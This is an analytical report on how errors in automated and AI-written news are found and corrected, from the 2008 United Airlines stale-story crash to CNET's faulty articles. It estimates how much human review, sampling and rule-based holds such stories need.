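Most of the outsiders who caught the errors already knew the facts. Bridgeton's police knew there had been no shooting, the food bank knew its own opening times, and anyone following Netflix could see its shares rising. People who needed the information could not easily tell that it was wrong, so the food bank's visitors learned of the mistake only when they arrived.

Outsiders probably find errors first less often than in nine cases out of eleven, because an error that an editor notices and quietly fixes is unlikely to become public. CNET is the best test because both outsiders and staff searched the same articles. Futurism exposed the compound interest explainer and some copied passages, but CNET's staff found most of the other faulty articles within days of starting to look. The staff could evidently find these errors, but the original editing had not led them to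 do so.

A publisher that uses a data feed can also learn of an error if the supplier withdraws the data, as the USGS did after the Nevada alert. The Sacramento Bee's false earthquake stories linked to deleted pages, so a program that checked the links in its earthquake stories once a day could have found them.

### The United Airlines story of September 2008

In September 2008, United Airlines' parent company briefly lost more than a billion dollars in value after software presented an old newspaper story as new. The story was genuine, written by a person almost six years earlier, and nobody had rewritten it.

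The Chicago Tribune published the story on 10 December 2002, when United Airlines really had filed for bankruptcy protection. A copy was still on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. The Los Angeles Times' *United it fell* traces the trouble to someone who came across that copy late one night while looking up airline cancellation policies. Few people would have been reading the business pages at that hour, so that visit may have been enough to put the story on the site's list of popular business stories.

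*Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives Google's records of when the link appeared. Google's crawler, a program that looks for new web pages, did not find the link at 1:17 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday 7 September. At 1:36 a.m. it found the link and followed it. The article had no date of its own, but the page had that day's date at the top, so Google News indexed the story as new. Three minutes later somebody clicked through to it from Google News.

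The story then did no apparent harm for about 33 hours. On Monday morning a reporter for Income Securities Advisors, a newsletter that covers the bonds of troubled companies, ran a routine web search for "bankruptcy 2008". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, the reporter thought the story was new because of the date and because the page also had an item about Hurricane Ike, which was then in the news. At 10:53 a.m. the reporter posted a summary to Bloomberg's terminals, which traders around the world use.

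Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed what happened to the shares:

| Time on 8 September (Eastern) | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Previous close | $12.30 | |
| 10:53 a.m. | $11.85 | Summary appears on Bloomberg terminals |
| 10:57 a.m. | | Steep fall begins |
| 11:00 a.m. | $3.00 | Lowest price, 76% below the previous close |
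| 11:07 a.m. | About $8 | Nasdaq halts trading |
| 12:30 p.m. | About $11.25 | Trading resumes |
| Close | $10.92 | Down 11.2% on the day |

CJR's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008) says Bloomberg's own reporters published a denial at 11:06, while Carvalho and colleagues date the first denial to 11:16. Either way, much of the recovery to $8 came before most traders could have read a denial, so some of them presumably doubted the news or thought $3 was too cheap. Bloomberg's reporters then added to the confusion at 11:07, seconds after the halt, by publishing a headline saying that United had filed for bankruptcy after all.

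It is unclear how much of the selling was automatic. The price fell almost $9 in three minutes, which suggests that trading programs took part, but people with terminals had also had four minutes to read the headline. Carvalho and colleagues cite research by Lei and Li showing that investors traded aggressively across several markets at once, but both people and programs can do that.

Tribune, which owned the Sun-Sentinel, blamed everyone who had passed the story on. It pointed out that the reader comments below the article were dated 2002, and Out-Law News quotes its complaint that apparently nobody had "actually bothered to read the story itself." The text also gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares were trading at about $12. Tribune's criticism was fair to the newsletter's reporter, who could have caught the error by reading a few paragraphs, but less fair to Google, whose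 crawler had taken the date from Tribune's own page.

CJR considered Bloomberg's terminals more important, because the story had been searchable on Google News since early Sunday without moving the price. Bloomberg labelled the newsletter's items as coming from an outside source. Its competitor Dow Jones said its own journalists edited all the outside material it distributed. That policy might have stopped the story if the editor had read it more closely than the newsletter's reporter did.

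United's shares didn't fully recover right after the denial. Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the shares should have been worth from movements in the stock market, airline shares and oil. The price was still unusually low after three trading sessions and reached the expected level only on the seventh day. Their model explained only about 40% of the normal variation in the shares, so the exact number of days is uncertain. They found no evidence for any of the explanations they tested, such as thinner trading or fears about the banks in the week before Lehman Brothers collapsed.

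Shares in four other airlines, which the story was not about, were down 25.6% to 31.8% at their lowest that morning and took about as long to recover. At the worst point, the five companies together had lost about $3.5 billion in market value.

The error lasted about a day and a half after it reappeared, but most of the damage came in the seven minutes after it reached the terminals. Taking 33 hours to detect an error may be harmless when hardly anyone reads the story, but even ten minutes can be far too long on a trading desk.

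### Why corrections fall behind

Uncorrected copies of the Netflix and Nevada stories stayed online long after the AP and Reuters knew the truth. Similarly, in October 2026 the Port St Joe Star in Florida took down a column by an invented author, but another Florida paper, the Apalachicola Times, apparently still had it online when Tobitt added the case to the list. The column was part of an operation that OpenAI had traced to Iran.

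Earlier publication can also make the next editor less careful. The Canadian magazine Policy Options accepted an article from "Daniel Robson", apparently an AI-generated persona, partly because other Canadian publications had already run his work. Its editor, Les Perreaux, called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential." The newsletter's reporter made a similar mistake in 2008 by trusting a story because of the page it was on.

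The USGS should be able to correct errors more easily than any newspaper, because it has the email address of every subscriber who received a false alert. But in 2015 its deletion notices never arrived, and in 2017 its corrective email took about an hour. In August 2011 an analyst accidentally deleted the record of a real earthquake near San Leandro, California, and every subscriber who had received the original alert got a cancellation. The agency restored the event on its website about 40 minutes later but couldn't tell subscribers, because its software sent a new email only if the magnitude had changed significantly.

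Newspapers rarely correct the errors they publish. The ten American dailies in Scott Maier's 2007 study corrected only 1.9% of the stories in which sources had found errors, and none corrected more than 4.2%, according to Slate. Complaining made little difference. However, Maier relied on the sources' judgment of what was wrong, and the papers may have had good reason to refuse some requests.

Maier later wrote about the problem for Nieman Lab, which misspelled his name as Meier. He said the Washington Post's ombudsman had found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them from 2004. A newspaper can therefore know about an error for years without correcting it.

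Frequent corrections may be a good sign. The New York Times averaged one a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. A Slate writer thought the number rose because the paper had made it easier to complain, by email and a free phone line. By the same reasoning, a site with AI-written stories and hardly any corrections may just make it hard to complain.

Maier's figures don't cover whether corrections reach the people who saw the error, but a correction's position often makes this unlikely. In April 2026 the New York Times attributed a quote to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that an AI tool had made up while summarising his views. More than two weeks later the paper added a note at the bottom of the article. People who had already read the article would have had to go back to it and scroll to the end to see the note.

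### Which errors get into the record

Tobitt's list had 33 entries in October 2026. Ten were about fake contributors or experts, and 16 were about staff or genuine contributors who used AI, often against their publisher's rules. One was about a faked picture of Thai police officers in drag, which fooled several British papers. The remaining six were about AI-written articles that a publisher or its supplier was reportedly producing routinely.

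Only one of those six clearly involved unattended publishing. In 2025 an executive at Ventures Media, which publishes Elle and Marie Claire in Belgium, told the broadcaster VRT that the company was testing articles that "have not been editorially reviewed." The articles now carry a notice saying that the editorial team reviewed and edited them. The team may have done so after publication, but a reader who saw only the notice would assume the articles were reviewed before they were published.

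CNET is the only case from the table of eleven that appears on the list. Gannett, NewsBreak, Hoodline and Apple are missing, and there are no entries from 2024. This is partly because the list is recent. Tobitt described it as a new page in April 2026, when it had 12 entries. Press Gazette had added another 21 by October, six of them about incidents from before April.

The list is not evidence that unattended publishing goes wrong less often than fake freelancers do, because fake freelancers are easier to catch. They ask to be paid, which a publisher's own software never does. An unusual payment request gave away "Margaux Blanchard" at Wired, and an invoice in the wrong name exposed an invented columnist at the Mississippi Free Press. Four other entries mention text that a chatbot had left in the published copy, which any reader can recognise without checking facts.

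The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, has entries on Gannett, Hoodline, the Bridgeton shooting and the Nevada alert (*Incident 1303*). The Nevada entry records the type of risk and whether the harm was intentional, but not whether a person checked the output. Researchers therefore can't easily use the database to count errors published without human review.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the number of reports attached to an entry does not measure how much attention an error received. The Gannett entry has one report, from CNN, although many other outlets covered the story.

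*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps between a failure and an entry in an AI incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and record it. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each step let through half of the failures that reached it, only 1 in 64 would appear in the database.

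They also found that the database depended on a small group of people. It had 1,460 incidents when they counted, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors passed on news articles they had come across. A dramatic error in English by a well-known company therefore has a good chance of inclusion, but a wrong opening time has very little, because the person turned away may blame the charity and no journalist will hear of it. The food bank's case became public because Reuters was already investigating NewsBreak.

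Other errors stay hidden because people conceal them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that people may hide their use of AI at work when it breaks the rules, and that databases built around single events tend to miss harm that builds up gradually. A local site that gets one small detail wrong every day might never make a single error worth reporting to such a database.

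The known cases lean heavily towards errors that were funny, serious or easy to check. The missing mascots were funny, and the false murder charge was both serious and easy to check. Russell and colleagues' sample implied that their three-month collection alone contained about 4,000 faulty AI-generated articles. Tobitt's list has 33 entries from nearly four years, and although some cover dozens of articles, it can include only a tiny part of the total.

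Changes in the number of listed incidents are also hard to interpret. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI systems, public interest in AI leads to more reports, while growing familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. The study suggests that underreporting is by far the larger problem. If so, the number of listed errors could fall while the number of published errors rises, because another wrong match report or food bank time would no longer be news.

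## How much human review was enough

On election night in December 2019, about a dozen BBC journalists checked 689 automated stories, or about 57 each, according to Danzon Chambaud (2023), who interviewed members of the team. On 8 October 2026, one writer at Quartz published at least 52 articles, apparently with heavy use of AI. The number of stories per person was almost the same, but the BBC journalists were checking short template stories against election results, while the Quartz writer covered subjects ranging from dog breeds to cybersecurity. How much review is enough also depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how many errors a reviewer catches.

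### Errors that remain after review

Suppose a publisher releases N stories and a share p of the drafts contain an error. People read a share r of the drafts, and they fix a share d of the faulty ones they read. On average:

errors published = N × p × (1 − r × d)

In the two cases below, "errors" means stories with at least one error. Both cases assume that a reader fixes 80% of the faulty stories. One assumes an error rate of 1%, which is close to the AP's own estimate for its earnings stories. The other assumes 41%, the share of AI-labelled newspaper articles in which Russell and colleagues found an error. The 41% isn't an estimate for Quartz or any other single site.

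| Assumptions | Nobody reads the stories | Someone reads one in ten | Someone reads them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 template stories, p = 1%, d = 0.8 | 30 | 27.6 | 6 |
| 52 language model stories, p = 41%, d = 0.8 | 21.3 | 19.6 | 4.3 |

Review removes far more errors per hour from language model stories than from template stories. At five minutes a story, reading all 3,000 template stories takes 250 hours and removes 24 errors, or more than ten hours per error. Reading the 52 language model stories takes under four and a half hours and removes 17 errors, or about 15 minutes per error. Publishers who stopped reading template stories had a reasonable economic argument, but it doesn't apply to language model stories.

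The choice of tool can change p considerably. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three tools on questions about a set of documents. ChatGPT hallucinated in 6 of 15 answers and Gemini in 4 of 10, but Google's NotebookLM in only 2 of 15. At NotebookLM's rate, 52 unread stories would contain about seven errors, compared with about 21 at the rate of the other two. But fifteen answers are far too few to establish a rate, and answering questions isn't the same task as writing news.

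The same study found that hallucinations cluster. Gemini's faulty answers contained four on average. If an editor has an 80% chance of spotting each one independently, the chance of catching all four is 41%. Finding one invented fact should make an editor suspicious of the rest, so the real figure may be higher.

The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers add. These hardly matter when the software is often wrong, but they can outnumber the software's own errors when it is very accurate.

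### Reading a sample

Reading one story in ten removes few errors directly, as the table shows. A sample is more useful for exposing a fault that many stories share. If a fault affects a share p of the stories, the chance that n random stories include at least one example is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of stories contain a fault, a sample of 50 has a 40% chance of including a faulty story, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The reader must also recognise the fault. A reader who misses one fault in five would need to check about 373 stories for a 95% chance of finding one.

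A clean sample has a similar limit. If n random stories contain no errors, the highest error rate that is still plausible at the 95% level solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives roughly:

p = 3 ÷ n

If an editor reads 50 stories and finds no mistakes, the software's error rate could still be as high as 6%, or 180 errors in every 3,000 stories. If the editor reads 300 stories and finds none, the rate could still be as high as 1%.

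RADAR, the British local news service, checked about one in ten of its 250 or so versions of each template. A random sample of 25 has a 94% chance of including at least one faulty version if 25 of the 250 are faulty, but only a 41% chance if five are.

An editor can often do better by deliberately choosing which stories to review. The highest and lowest values, the zeros and the places with missing data are the most likely to break a template. When the BBC automated local stories about tree planting, the journalist looked at the dataset's extremes while building the template, according to Molumby.

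Sampling works less well for language models because each story can contain a different error. Checking 25 stories carefully can give a rough estimate of the error rate, but it won't show which of the other 225 are faulty. With either kind of software, even a full review, like the AP's before the Netflix error, covers only events that have already happened.

### Hold rules for rare, serious errors

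If one story in a batch of 4,000 contains a disastrous error, a random sample of 300 has only a 7.5% chance of including it. Editors would need to read 3,800 stories to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A hold rule can check all 4,000 in moments.

A rule for reports of new earthquakes could be:

Hold if the event time is more than 5 minutes in the future, or more than 6 hours in the past.

The five minutes allow for clocks that disagree slightly. This rule would have stopped Quakebot's false story in 2017.

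A rule for earnings stories could be:

Publishers should hold a story for human review if the current share price is less than half or more than twice the earlier price, or if the company split or merged its shares between the two dates.

In the AP's 2015 Netflix story, the ratio was about 0.29, so the first part of the rule would have been enough to hold it. Smaller splits need the second part. The rule would also have held a correct version, because Netflix shares had slightly more than doubled, but an editor could have released it quickly.

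Such false alarms are acceptable if they are uncommon. If the rule held 3% of 4,000 stories and each took five minutes to check, the work would take ten hours a quarter. Reading all 4,000 at the same speed would take 333 hours. The editor would also know why the program had held each story, and so where to look first.

Some newsrooms already use similar rules. Danzon Chambaud reports that the Washington Post's scripts showed an error message if vote shares totaled more than 100%, or if something other than a number appeared where a number belonged. Reuters had checks for missing data and impossible calculations such as division by zero. The Times of London let its data team republish an automated Covid story with new figures, but an editor had to check it again if the lead changed.

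Hold rules can't catch an error that looks normal. Before the 2019 election, a BBC journalist ran old results through the template and found that it reported a Conservative "gain" in a seat the party already held. The program had treated Stephen Barclay in the 2017 data and Steve Barclay in the 2019 data as different people. A gain is a plausible result, so a test for extreme values would not have flagged it. Only a couple of MPs had changed their names in this way. If this affected two of the 650 seats, a random sample of 50 stories would have had a 15% chance of including at least one of them.

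Simple rules are also less suited to free prose. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a tool that looks for AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact. In a test on 4,800 machine-generated sentences that people had already checked, it blocked 37.5% of those that all three annotators had judged free of errors. It couldn't detect hallucinations, which were the most common fault. The test was harsh, because the tool was built to protect the memory of AI systems, where dropping "according to the AP" is a serious mistake. But if it blocked error-free news sentences independently at the same 37.5% rate, it would stop 99% of flawless ten-sentence stories, and an editor would soon be reading nearly everything.

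Narrower rules should work better with language models. For example, a program can easily check whether a story gives a district attorney's title to the wrong person, but it is much harder to write a rule that recognises every quotation a model might invent.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The assumed detection rate of 80% may be too high. In an April 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, Biro and colleagues asked primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, adds that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors and that some drafts went out unedited.

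If editors did no better, d would be about one-third. The 52 language model stories in the earlier example would then contain about 14 errors after someone had read every story, instead of four. The physicians were experts in the subject and presumably knew that a mistake could injure someone, but they were taking part in a study and may have checked less carefully than they would for their own patients.

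Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors are probably easier to find in a transcript than in a draft full of new claims, because a reviewer can often compare the transcript with a recording or remember what was said. Even so, the paper warns that omissions are hard to spot, because nothing on the page looks wrong. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

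A useful benchmark for news review is fixing 88% of faulty articles, which would cut the share of articles with errors from 41% to 5%, the rate for articles labelled human-written. If reviewers caught errors at the same rate as the physicians, 27% of articles would still be wrong.

Automation bias helps explain why detection rates can be so low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer AI errors when making a correction took extra effort. This matters in a newsroom, where correcting a draft may take a phone call but publishing it usually takes one click. According to the report, the strength of the bias also depends on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

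Journalists, too, sometimes leave AI errors uncorrected. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) studied journalists who used AI to turn news into short videos. Some, including professionals, filmed scripts without fixing phrases the AI had plainly made up. The study doesn't give a detection rate, but its researchers were surprised that people deferred to AI in their own field of expertise. The researchers suggest marking which passages AI wrote so that editors know where to focus.

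Editors probably can't find those passages by instinct. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments about news texts and could not reliably distinguish machine-written from human-written ones. Text from small models was as hard to identify as text from a much larger one. Participants judged who wrote each text, not whether it was true, so the study did not directly test how well people detect errors.

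Telling reviewers what to look for seems to help. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts examined AI answers about scholarly papers. At first they rarely noticed invented citation details, and one did so only because the expert's own name was wrong. Five experts identified such details once they had a list of error types, though the practice they had gained by then may account for some of the improvement. News editors could use a similar list, with separate checks for quotations, job titles, dates and places.

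None of these studies gives a detection rate for news editors checking AI-written articles. CNET's editors missed problems in at least 41 of 77 articles, but their detection rate is also unknown because CNET never said how many problems they had fixed before publication.

### Similar ratios with different results

RADAR's ratio was also close to the BBC's and Quartz's. In early 2019, its five data reporters and two editors produced about 8,000 stories a month, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Boosting local news with data journalism and automation* (2019). With 21 working days in a month, that is about 54 stories per person per day.

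| Operation | Stories | People | Stories per person per day | Share read first | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC election, December 2019 | 689 in one night | About 12 | About 57 | All | One error, which a journalist introduced |
| RADAR, early 2019 | About 8,000 a month | 7 | About 54 | About 10% | No public error count |
| Quartz, 8 October 2026 | At least 52 | 1 | At least 52 | Unknown | No public error count |
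| CNET, 2022–23 | 77 in under ten weeks | Unknown | Fewer than 2 across the whole team | All, according to CNET | 41 articles corrected |

CNET had by far the fewest stories per editor and the worst known result. A publisher's promise to limit stories per editor therefore means little unless the publisher also says what the editors check.

### The BBC's election stories

The BBC's figures are the most detailed of the four. BBC News' *General Election 2019* (2019) counts 649 stories in English and 40 in Welsh, and says a human editor checked each one before publication. Danzon Chambaud's interviews describe the same process in detail, which makes the claim more credible than a website disclaimer.

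BBC News Labs' *General election 2019* (2019) says the team published about 100,000 words in ten hours, an average of 145 words a story. If all twelve journalists worked the full ten hours, they had just over ten minutes per story, including time spent waiting for results. Checking a story could take much less time. One editor admitted spending ten minutes adding local knowledge to the story about his own constituency, in which time he could have checked ten others.

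Much of the work had happened before election night. The BBC's political research unit helped identify dozens of unusual cases, such as candidates who had changed party and seats that might change party for the first time in decades. When a result arrived, the journalists received an automatic message with a link to the story and, for these seats, a note about what was unusual. They also had a checklist of likely mistakes and could compare each story with the BBC's results page. Because journalists would be checking stories at four in the morning, the project's staff made the instructions as explicit as possible.

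A journalist outside the project made the only mistake anyone spotted that night. The template had correctly put an MP's first name after "Sir", and the journalist changed it to the surname. Reviewers did improve some of the software's text. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Tow Center newsletter* (2022) describes a software engineer who corrected headlines that said the winner had more than 50% of the vote when the share was more than 75%. The headlines were true but could have made a landslide look close.

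If the software made no factual errors in 689 stories and the reviewers missed nothing, the rule of 3 ÷ n puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 0.4% for similar elections with the same template. No independent audit seems to have tested this. The newsletter's writer had studied the experiments for the BBC's research department, and BBC News Labs was describing its own project. Still, candidates and local parties read constituency results closely, so a wrong winner or majority would probably have drawn complaints.

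The stories were also unusually easy to check because they contained no quotations and no analysis of what the result meant. BBC journalists added context by hand for a few important seats. The experiment is good evidence of how much review is enough for simple stories with an authoritative source, but not for a language model's summary of a political speech.

### RADAR and its customers

RADAR put most of its effort into the templates. Each reporter wrote about two a week, so each one took more than two days of one person's work. Software then produced about 200 local versions of each. Verdict gives slightly different figures, with six journalists using about 40 datasets a month, but the total is again around 8,000 stories. The original plan, described in PA Media Group's *Trial of automated news service underway*, was to create up to 30,000.

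An editor told Danzon Chambaud that RADAR's team normally handled one or two projects a day but went up to four or five during the pandemic because so much data was coming out, and that this briefly put the newsroom under pressure. If the team still had seven people and produced 200 versions of each story, five projects a day would mean about 143 stories per person. No major RADAR error from that period is publicly known, though a wrong figure for one district could easily have gone unnoticed.

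The newspapers that subscribed to RADAR could provide a second check on its stories, but JPI Media published 95% of them with only small changes to the text. An October 2018 audit by RADAR found that print titles reworked about half of the stories and websites about one in five.

Thäsler-Kordonouri and Barling (2023), in *Automated Journalism in UK Local Newsrooms*, interviewed two RADAR employees and nine journalists and editors who used the service. Most of the users trusted the data because they had no time to check it. One found the service reliable because the Press Association was behind it, and another called the process "a bit of a black box". An editor said many newsrooms in their company ran the stories untouched. A few interviewees did check the sources, partly to protect themselves.

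A town's story could therefore reach readers without anyone at RADAR or the newspaper having read that version. For most stories this was probably a reasonable risk, because a journalist had written the template, the figures came from public bodies, and the articles linked to the data. But public bodies also make mistakes. A BBC technologist told Danzon Chambaud that some datasets are withdrawn, or amended and republished. For its stories about hospital waiting times, the BBC waited a while before using new data and ran extra checks on it. Checking one version in ten against the original dataset would not catch errors in the dataset itself.

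RADAR is often presented as a success, which is justified commercially because it gave newspapers local stories they could not have produced themselves. Its accuracy is harder to judge because there is no public error count. The available evidence shows only that the system ran for years at a high volume without a well-known failure.

### Quartz

The Quartz writer's 52 articles came to around 20,000 words, according to Waugh, or about 385 words each. An eight-hour day allows about nine minutes per article, and reading one at an ordinary pace takes about a minute and a half of that.

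If an article makes 30 factual claims and the writer does nothing but check them, each claim gets 18 seconds. That may be enough to find the matching sentence in a press release that is already open, but not to trace a quotation to its original source or phone someone who might know that the release is wrong. Most of the articles were rewrites from other sources, so the faster check was at least possible.

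The range of subjects made review harder. The BBC's journalists checked the same few facts all night and could learn where mistakes were likely. The Quartz writer, who appears to be a digital marketing expert, covered energy companies, drug research, the stock market and choosing a dog for a family with children. Few people could spot a subtle error in all these subjects.

Readers would also find it hard to report an error to the writer, who has no biography or public email address on the site. That could delay detection and lower the published correction rate. The articles' accuracy probably depended much more on the sources and the software than on the person whose name was on them, though none of this shows that the articles were inaccurate.

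### cleveland.com and the Daily Beast

The website of Cleveland's Plain Dealer has an "Express Desk" that uses AI to help produce stories, which the paper says are "reviewed and edited by staff". In September 2026 the desk published a story about a county law director's resignation under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter who was on her honeymoon. Durbin said she had neither written nor reviewed a word of it (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper*). The paper removed her name and said it had added the byline "in error".

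There is no sign that the story itself was wrong. Someone may have read the text carefully but missed the byline, which publishing systems often store separately. A colleague who checked the byline might well have known that Durbin was away. The case shows why a review should cover the whole finished page, including the headline, picture and byline as well as the AI-written text. It doesn't show the desk's oversight ratio, because the number of stories per editor isn't public.

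The Daily Beast, an American news site, tried AI on a smaller task, writing 150-word news summaries called "cheats". Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that the experiment had guardrails but an error got through.

If 1.7% of claims are false, as in the earlier calculation from Russell's figures, a summary with eight claims has about a 13% chance of containing at least one error. A site that published ten such summaries a day without checking them would average more than one error a day. One known mistake at the Daily Beast is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether the guardrails worked badly or caught nearly everything.

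### The ratios that the evidence supports

The BBC and RADAR show that one person can be responsible for 50 to 60 templated stories a day without an obvious increase in errors. These were short stories based on public data, and journalists had written and tested the templates beforehand. BBC staff read every story and RADAR staff read about a tenth, and neither approach led to a known disaster. The share of stories that people read may matter less than the quality of the template, provided that somebody tests unusual cases and hold rules stop the ones nobody thought to test.

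The limit could be much higher than 60, because once a template is sound, producing the thousandth version takes no more human effort than the tenth. It would make more sense for a publisher to limit the number of new templates per person, since a mistake in a template can enter hundreds of stories at once. RADAR's normal rate was two new templates a week for each reporter.

There is no comparable figure for language models, because no publisher seems to have released an independent error count for AI-written articles alongside the number its editors handled per day. The CNET case shows that review can fail even when editors have few articles, if they improve the prose without checking the facts. The Quartz case shows that one person can publish 52 articles in a day, but leaves open whether one person can check that many.

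If an article contains 30 claims and each takes a minute to verify, one person could check 16 articles in eight hours with no breaks or other duties. A rewrite of a single press release, with ten claims at 30 seconds each, would take five minutes, so the same person could check 96. The claim counts and checking times are assumptions, and few people could concentrate that hard for eight hours. But the sixfold difference suggests that any sensible limit has to depend on how many claims a story makes and how easily an editor can check them against a source.

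Some publishers already use less human review than the evidence covers. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Omar Billawala, a part-time contracts attorney, runs AI-written Daily News titles in San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland, and spends four to six hours a day on all three, an average of at most two hours per city. After publication, the company's software scores articles on newsworthiness, the sources they cite and political leaning, none of which establishes whether a story is true. Eleven Daily News titles have no local editor. Unless somebody else reads their stories before publication, the number of errors they publish depends entirely on how much the software writes and how often it is wrong.
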